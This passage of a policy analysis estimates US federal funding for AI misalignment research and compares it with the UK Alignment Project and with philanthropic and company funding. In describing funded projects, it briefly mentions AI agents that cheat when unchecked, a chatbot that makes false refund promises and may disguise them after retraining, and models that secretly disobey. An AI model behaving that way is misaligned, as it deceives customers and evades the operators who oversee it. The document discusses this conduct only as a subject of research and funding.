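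Most other defense spending on AI reliability is broad and poorly documented. NITRD reports $324 million for DARPA's programs mainly about AI in FY2025. The ANSR program's $19 million was equal to about 6% of that, so 10% is a reasonable central guess for all the broad work outside AI Forge. The high case uses 20% and assumes that the AI Quantified program is adjacent and costs $10 million a year. The FY2025 estimate includes half of a $9.3 million budget line for the Pentagon's AI office, which pays partly for assurance, according to HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*. The president requested nothing for that line in FY2026, so that year's estimate omits it.

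The Department of Energy estimate counts 1% of the department's AI research money as broad work, and up to 3% in the high case. These are roughly the shares that went to checking AI in the Genesis Mission. FY2026 also includes $3.5 million to $11 million for the Genesis awards. The central case adds $1 million a year for adjacent work by laboratory scientists, enough to fund a handful of people.

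### The totals

The tables show low, central and high figures in millions of dollars. "Awarded" means announced award totals spread over their terms, which can be higher than what an agency has obligated so far.

FY2025:

| Channel | Stage | Core | Adjacent | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | Mostly awarded | 0.3 / 1.3 / 4.0 | 2.5 / 4.7 / 10.5 | 8 / 20 / 33 |
| AI center | Appropriated | 0 / 0.5 / 2.0 | 0.5 / 1.5 / 3.0 | 5 / 8 / 10 |
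| Other NIST | Appropriated | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 2.1 / 4.1 | 4 / 12 / 21 |
| AI Forge | Not yet launched | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other defense | Appropriated | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 10.0 | 19 / 37 / 74 |
| Energy | Appropriated | 0 / 0 / 1.0 | 0 / 1.0 / 3.0 | 0 / 5 / 14 |
| Total | | 0.3 / 1.8 / 7.0 | 3.0 / 9.3 / 30.6 | 36 / 82 / 152 |

FY2026:

| Channel | Stage | Core | Adjacent | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
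| NSF | Mostly awarded | 0.3 / 1.3 / 4.0 | 2.5 / 4.7 / 10.5 | 11 / 23 / 36 |
| AI center | Appropriated | 0 / 0.6 / 2.2 | 0.6 / 1.7 / 3.3 | 6 / 9 / 10 |
| Other NIST | Appropriated | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 2.3 / 4.5 | 5 / 14 / 23 |
| AI Forge | Projected | 0 / 1.0 / 5.0 | 0 / 3.5 / 7.0 | 0 / 3 / 6 |
| Other defense | Awarded or carried over from FY2025 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 10.0 | 3 / 32 / 65 |
| Energy | Awarded or carried over from FY2025 | 0 / 0 / 1.0 | 0 / 1.0 / 3.0 | 4 / 12 / 25 |
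| Total | | 0.3 / 2.9 / 12.2 | 3.1 / 13.2 / 38.3 | 29 / 93 / 165 |

The low and high totals are extreme, because each requires every uncertain assumption to be wrong in the same direction. The high figures for the three classes also can't all be right, because the AI center would then be spending more than its budget. NSF's figures are about the same in both years because most of its grants run through both. The FY2025 figure is slightly too high, since some of the awards are newer.

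Neither table includes money that the president has only requested. Gates and Szakal list $28.0 million for the AI center in FY2027, which would add about $0.9 million if 5% went to core research.

A similar table of obligations isn't possible because NIST does not report the AI center's share and the available figures for NSF grants and defense contracts are incomplete.

### What would change the answer

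Three choices make a large difference to the central estimate for core research.

| Assumption | FY2025 core | FY2026 core |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | $1.8 million | $2.9 million |
| Interpretability counts as core | $4.7 million | $8.3 million |
| The AI center's whole budget counts as core | $11.3 million | $13.3 million |
| Both of the above | $14.2 million | $18.7 million |
| AI Forge has paid nothing | $1.8 million | $1.9 million |

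Counting interpretability as core would add $5.4 million in FY2026: about $2.9 million from NSF, including funding for the Northeastern facility, and $2.5 million from AI Forge's five interpretability challenges. Someone who thinks researchers will never detect a deceptive model without understanding its internals could reasonably consider all interpretability to be alignment research, but the same money also pays for work with other aims.

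Counting the AI center's whole budget changes the estimate more and is harder to justify. Core research would appear to grow more than sixfold in FY2025, even though no scientist changed what they worked on. The center's best-known reports, on Chinese models, are not research on misalignment. Most people who count the whole budget probably still think of the center as the AI Safety Institute.

AI Forge is the most doubtful entry in the FY2026 table. Granted AI lists August 24, 2026, as the deadline for its first competition, which left 37 days in the fiscal year to choose winners and negotiate subcontracts. DARPA may have committed money to Riverside Research before September 30, but probably little of it had reached a university by then. $1.9 million is the better central estimate of the money researchers could spend in FY2026.

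An average is also a poor guide when there are so few awards. If each of the five first-round projects addressed a challenge chosen at random from the 15, with repeats allowed, the chance that none would address either core challenge would be (13/15)⁵, or about 49%. A single core award at the maximum of $1.5 million would exceed NSF's entire central figure for core research.

The estimate also depends on the multiplier for NSF. If the web searches had found every core grant, core research would come to about $0.8 million in FY2025 and $1.9 million in FY2026, even with AI Forge included. Reading the abstracts of a few hundred randomly chosen recent NSF awards, as the Federation of American Scientists did for earlier years, could improve this part of the estimate a good deal.

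### Double counting and hidden spending

AI Forge shows how easily the same money can be counted more than once. DARPA and NSF might both report the first round. Spending records could also include both the government's payment to Riverside Research and Riverside's payments to universities. Adding all four entries would count $7.5 million as $30 million. The safest method is to count only the money that universities receive.

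NITRD's figures also overlap. The $11.6 billion total for federal computing research in FY2025 already includes the $1.8 billion of AI work in areas such as robotics, so adding the two would count that AI work twice. The national laboratories' lists of Genesis projects probably overlap too, since a laboratory's list can include projects that others lead.

Classified research could make these totals too low, because the official figures leave it out, according to Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis*. NITRD lists IARPA, which ran the TrojAI program, as a participating agency, but NITRD's budget tables have no row for it. The intelligence agencies have good reason to study whether a model might deceive its operators, and even one secret $10 million program would be several times the central estimate for core research. There is no public basis for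 guessing whether such a program exists, so the totals here cover only unclassified work.

The estimate counts each award in full, including overhead, which reduces the amount left for research. At a 50% overhead rate, the Amherst team would have about $100,000 of its $150,000 a year to spend on research, which might support one graduate student and part of a professor's summer salary. National laboratories also charge projects for general costs, such as security and maintenance, and do not always publish the rate for a particular project. If a third of every award went to overhead, the $1.9 million that may have been available for core research in FY2026 would cover about $1.3 million in salaries, computing and other direct costs.

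Keyword searches can return irrelevant awards and miss relevant ones. The University of Florida's *Department of Energy Genesis Mission grant to UF-led team will speed up* (2026) describes an award for an "autonomous artificial intelligence platform". A search for research on controlling autonomous AI might well return it, but the team will use the platform to find stronger, more heat-resistant materials for aircraft and nuclear plants, so none of the award is for misalignment research. A search for "misalignment" would also miss a project that tests whether agents "cheat".

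Estimates based on searches of contract descriptions can have large errors. Denford and colleagues used this method and found AI contracts with a potential value of $91.8 billion, about 22 times the official figure for all federal AI research in FY2025. Agencies had obligated only $7.2 billion of this and might never spend the rest. The search also could not separate research from other purchases, and it left out grants, which pay for most alignment research at universities.

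### Misalignment research as a share of federal AI research

By the central estimate, about 0.04% of federal AI research money in FY2025 went to core research on misalignment, based on NITRD's total of $4.19 billion. Of every $1,000 the government spent on AI research, 43 cents went to core research, about $2.20 to adjacent research, and about $20 to broad research. If all the high figures were used, core research's share would be 0.17%.

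The FY2026 share is harder to calculate because there is no enacted total to divide by. Core research for FY2026 comes to about 0.07% of the FY2025 total, or 0.05% if AI Forge paid nothing. Dividing by NITRD's $2.82 billion for FY2026 would give 0.10%, but that compares money Congress provided with a request it largely rejected. If interpretability and the AI center's whole budget both count as core, the share rises to about 0.45%.

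These shares are small partly because the total includes a lot of work that no one would expect to deal with misalignment, such as medical research at the National Institutes of Health. Excluding those institutes would raise the core share in FY2025 from 0.04% to 0.06%. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) puts all federal research and development at $192.2 billion in FY2025, of which AI was only about 2%. Core misalignment research received roughly one dollar in every 107,000 of that total.

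## Comparison with the UK's Alignment Project and private funders

Britain has a grant program specifically for misalignment research. The UK AI Security Institute, the British counterpart of the US testing center, launched the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025, one week after the White House published the AI Action Plan. The fund has since grown from about £15 million to £27 million (about $36 million) and has funded 60 projects, at least four of them led from American universities. British taxpayers paid for only part of this, but their share probably exceeds what the US government spends on core research.

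### What the fund pays for

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, the Alignment Project asks researchers to address one of two questions: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, or how to build systems that don't try. These questions roughly match two of the 15 challenges DARPA listed for AI Forge, sandboxing and steerability, but the UK institute built a whole program around them.

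The institute arranged its research agenda by academic discipline, so that an economist or a cognitive scientist could find a suitable problem. Many of the questions concern scalable oversight, including a method called debate (the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*). In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Researchers hope a lie will be harder to defend than the truth, which would let the judge supervise systems that know more than she does.

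Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. Most projects last between six months and two years, with one year as the default. Researchers can also get cloud computing and regular advice from the institute's scientists. At the launch, Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Start-ups can also apply, but they may receive an investment in exchange for shares instead of a grant.

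The £27 million averages £450,000 (about $600,000) for each of the 60 projects. A typical NSF grant on alignment is about the same size but has to last three to five years.

### How the institute chose the projects

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 short proposals from 42 countries and shortlisted 101, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Each shortlisted team then worked with one of the institute's researchers for about four weeks to improve its plan and budget. A separate panel judged the revised proposals so that nobody would assess one they had helped write.

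About 7% of Alignment Project applicants won grants, compared with about 20% at NSF. But the rules on who could apply were much looser than AI Forge's. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it did not restrict nationality or limit the number of proposals from one university, so alignment researchers did not have to compete with other labs at their university for a single place. Independent researchers could also apply, and the institute would usually pair them with an organization to manage the money.

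The payment rules are less generous. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones. A two-person nonprofit may not be able to cover salaries until the money arrives, as a large university easily can.

### What core misalignment research looks like

Ben Van Roy of Stanford is building a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk, according to Stanford University's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. A toy example shows why such a model might be useful. Suppose an AI agent gains a reward *b* each time it cheats unnoticed and loses *c* each time someone catches it. If its operators check a fraction *p* of its work, cheating pays on average whenever

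(1 − p) × b > p × c

If the penalty for cheating is nine times the reward, an agent gains on average by cheating whenever the operators check less than 10% of its work. Van Roy's model would have to cover much more, including whether training would lead the agent to discover cheating. But if it worked, developers could estimate some dangers without building a dangerous system.

Linglong Kong of the University of Alberta is studying whether developers can reliably correct a model that already misbehaves. For example, a phone company might catch its chatbot promising false refunds and retrain it on a few hundred corrected conversations. If the false refunds stop, the chatbot may have become honest, or it may now promise "account credits" that nobody will pay. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes Kong's aim as establishing whether corrective training can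 be a trustworthy safety mechanism or whether developers need more fundamental safeguards.

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to design a system that would be safer from the start. One part of its "Scientist AI" proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue its own goals. Reading their exchange will help people only if it reflects what the system is computing, and whether it does is an open research problem. Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board. The institute's rules required it to consider conflicts of interest, but it did not explain in its announcement how it handled this one.

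Some of the other projects are adjacent to alignment. Bei Jiang, also at Alberta, wants to measure failures too rare to show up in ordinary testing. If an agent passes 3,000 random tests with no failures, statisticians can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 tries. Showing by the same method that it fails less than once in a million tries would take about 3 million tests with no failures. Jiang plans to adapt statistical tools that other fields use for rare events. Her methods would apply both to a model that secretly disobeys its operators and to one that a hacker has tricked.

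Nine projects have public descriptions detailed enough to classify:

| Subject | Lead researchers or organization | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero | Core |
| Mathematical model of misalignment | Van Roy, Stanford | Core |
| Data needed to learn people's honest preferences | Duchi, Stanford | Core |
| Incentives and memory design for AI systems | Bergemann, Yale, and Morris, MIT | Core |
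| Guarantees for groups of AI agents | Jin, Toronto | Core |
| Corrective training | Kong, Alberta | Core |
| More predictable training methods | Silverstein and Ganguli, Stanford | Adjacent |
| Rare failures | Jiang, Alberta | Adjacent |
| Physics data for studying how AI learns | Kahn, Toronto | Adjacent |

Six of the nine publicized projects are core, compared with one of the 11 projects in the first round of NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. The institute and its partners may have publicized the projects closest to the fund's purpose, so the share among all funded projects could be lower than two-thirds.

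The fund also pays for American research, through four projects at Yale, MIT and Stanford. If the three core projects received average grants, their total would be about $1.8 million, or about 60% of the central estimate of $2.9 million for all US federal funding for core research in FY2026.

### Separating British public money from gifts

The £27 million comes from many sources, and the British government has not published its own share.

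| Type of backer | Members | Amounts made public |
|---|---|---|
| British public bodies | AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | None identified |
| Other governments | Canada, Australia | C$1 million from Canada |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Anthropic | £5.6 million from OpenAI; up to £5 million in credits from AWS |
| Philanthropies and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy and others | None identified |

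OpenAI and Canada together gave about £6.1 million, which leaves at most about £21 million from the other funders, including Britain. Britain's actual contribution must be lower, because the other backers also contributed. The AWS credits might account for another £5 million, but the government did not say whether it included them in the total.

The backers don't seem to pool all their money. Canada's contribution, for example, goes through the research organization CIFAR to four projects at Canadian universities, which receive C$165,000 each for a year. A list of who pays for each of the 60 projects would therefore show how much of the total is British public money. Without one, half the total, or £13.5 million, is a reasonable guess.

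The total is slightly uncertain. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in March 2026 that the consortium was distributing "up to £27m" (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*), but the fund's website later listed the amount awarded as "over £27 million".

### Annual spending and spending per person

The formula used for American grants gives an estimate of £9 million (about $12 million) a year in British public spending on core research, assuming that Britain paid half of the £27 million, two-thirds of its share went to core research, and the average project lasts a year. The low estimate below assumes that Britain paid a quarter and that projects last 18 months, while the high estimate assumes three-quarters and one year.

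| Core research | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public money through the fund | $4 million | $12 million | $18 million |
| US federal money, FY2026 | $0.3 million | $2.9 million | $12.2 million |
| British spending per person | 6 cents | 17 cents | 26 cents |
| US spending per person | 0.1 cents | 0.8 cents | 3.6 cents |

On the central estimates, Britain spends about four times as much as the United States in total and 20 times as much per person. The ranges for total spending overlap, so the US could conceivably be spending more. Britain spends more per person even if its low estimate and the high US estimate are both right.

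The British figures omit spending on the institute's own researchers, while the US figures include an allowance for research inside the federal testing center. The British figures also omit Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk research. ARIA wants mathematical assurances about what AI systems will do, and some of that work might count as core.

But Britain may not spend this much every year. When the government announced the first grants in February 2026, it promised a second round that summer (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). By August, the UK AI Security Institute considered a similar program in 2026 "unlikely", although it expected to offer other academic grants (*The Alignment Project*). If nothing replaces the fund for a year, Britain's average annual spending over two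 years falls to about $6 million, still twice the central US estimate.

### Time from announcement to first award

The UK AI Security Institute announced its first grants on February 20, 2026, 205 days after launching the fund. According to its *How to apply*, it had planned to notify winners in November 2025, about three months earlier.

AI Forge has not clearly been slower than the UK's Alignment Project at this stage. DARPA launched it on June 1, 2026, and had not announced a winner by December 8, 190 days later. If DARPA names one by December 23, it will have taken no longer than the British program did.

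The larger difference came before the launch. On July 23, 2025, the White House's Action Plan recommended the program that became AI Forge. Seven months later, Britain had chosen 60 projects, while DARPA was still more than three months from publishing its research agenda. Unlike the Action Plan, the British fund had money and an application form ready on the day it was announced, though officials must also have prepared it before then.

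### The institute's whole budget

The Alignment Project is a small part of what Britain spends on its AI Security Institute, which also tests new models, studies cyberattacks and biological weapons, and writes evaluation software. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which runs the institute, counted more than 100 technical staff there (DSIT, 2026), while the US center's budget would probably support 25 to 46 staff of all kinds.

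In a November story for ABC News, the Associated Press put the US center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. Britain's 2025 spending plan set aside £240 million for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, which does not give the period. If the money covers four years, as the government's research budgets in that plan do, the institute gets £60 million a year, or about $80 million at late October's rate of $1.34 to the pound. That matches the AP's ratio. If the money covers only three years, the US center gets about one-eleventh as much as the institute.

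The gap may soon widen. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over three years, the money would raise the institute's budget to about £100 million a year, 13 times the US center's $10 million. If Congress gave the center the $28.0 million the president requested, the ratio would fall to about five.

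These budgets are a poor measure of spending on alignment research, since most of each budget probably pays for other work. Adding the institute's budget to the Alignment Project's would also count some money twice, because the institute is one of the project's funders.

### What private funders spend

Open Philanthropy has long been the largest philanthropic funder of this research. It gave about $12 million to technical work on alignment and oversight in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder. The $12 million slightly exceeds the central estimate of about $11 million for all federal core and adjacent research in FY2025.

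Its spending then seems to have grown. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to award about $40 million within months. Technical AI safety covers more than misalignment, so the two figures don't show how fast its alignment funding rose.

Schmidt Sciences, another American philanthropy, announced $10 million for 27 AI safety projects in early 2025. The first aim of its 2026 call for proposals was to explain and forecast misalignment in advanced systems, according to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. Professors who found no suitable NSF program that spring could have applied to Schmidt Sciences instead.

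AI companies' spending on alignment is much harder to measure, because they don't normally report it separately from their other research. Their gifts are easier to trace. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to the British fund, more than twice the central estimate for US federal core research in FY2026.

AI companies' combined spending on internal alignment research is very likely many times the federal total. For illustration, a team of 50 researchers at $500,000 each, a low figure for a leading company once computing is included, would cost $25 million a year, and several companies have alignment teams.

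Company pledges warrant as much caution as federal ones. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the alignment of superhuman AI. The pledge was to run over four years, but OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

### Whether federal money is still needed

The case against federal funding is that companies have the most advanced models, the computers to study them and a commercial reason to make them follow instructions, while philanthropies and the British government already support professors at American universities. An official could also cite the White House's FY2028 warning about crowding fields that have plenty of private capital. If a federal grant replaced a private one, taxpayers would pay for research that would have happened anyway.

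On that last point, the Alignment Project offers some evidence that university researchers, at least, have not run out of useful work. The institute started with £15 million, enough for about 33 average projects, and funded 60 after new backers joined. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that the company's gift increased the number of already vetted projects the fund could support, so good proposals had been short of money. Another 41 shortlisted projects received nothing. Some were probably too weak to fund, but supporting all of them at the average grant size would have cost about $25 million.

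The case against federal money is stronger for research that requires the newest models. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reports doubts about how much voluntary coalitions can achieve while private companies largely control access to the most powerful systems. A government grant solves this problem only if it comes with an agreement that lets researchers study a model's internals. Without that access, a company team can often do the same experiment sooner and on a better model.

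Supporters of public funding reply that it lets researchers work independently of AI companies. A company may hesitate to publish a study showing that its product deceives customers, and an outside team can test ideas that the company has rejected. OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It wrote that AI labs have no lasting advantage in many kinds of research, and that the field needs outside work that would still matter if today's methods stopped working.

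Public programs can also depend on companies. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the British fund. It says its gift did not influence the selection, which is plausible because experts had already reviewed the proposals. Still, the fund's rules allow each backer to score applications by its own criteria, and one of the fund's advisers, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Public money also does not protect researchers from the government, as the halt in the US center's reports shows. NSF offers more independence than the British fund or the US center because it lets professors choose their own research questions.

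Whether results are open also depends on the terms of the grant. Researchers in the Alignment Project own what they invent but must let the fund use it freely. The institute decides on publication limits case by case, and it told applicants to check with their funders before releasing results. A philanthropy could easily offer more open terms, so openness alone is a weak reason to prefer public money.

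Training researchers is a better reason for federal funding. AI Forge pays for only one year of a doctorate that usually takes five or more. The Alignment Project pays for up to two, and under its rules the money is not meant to cover a full doctorate. Companies can hire trained researchers, but they have less reason to spend years training someone who may then join a competitor. NSF's grants of three to five years fit a doctorate much better, provided the agency doesn't cancel them. If a student costs $100,000 a year in stipend, tuition and overhead, $5 million a year would support 50 doctoral students in alignment, about ten of whom would graduate each year.
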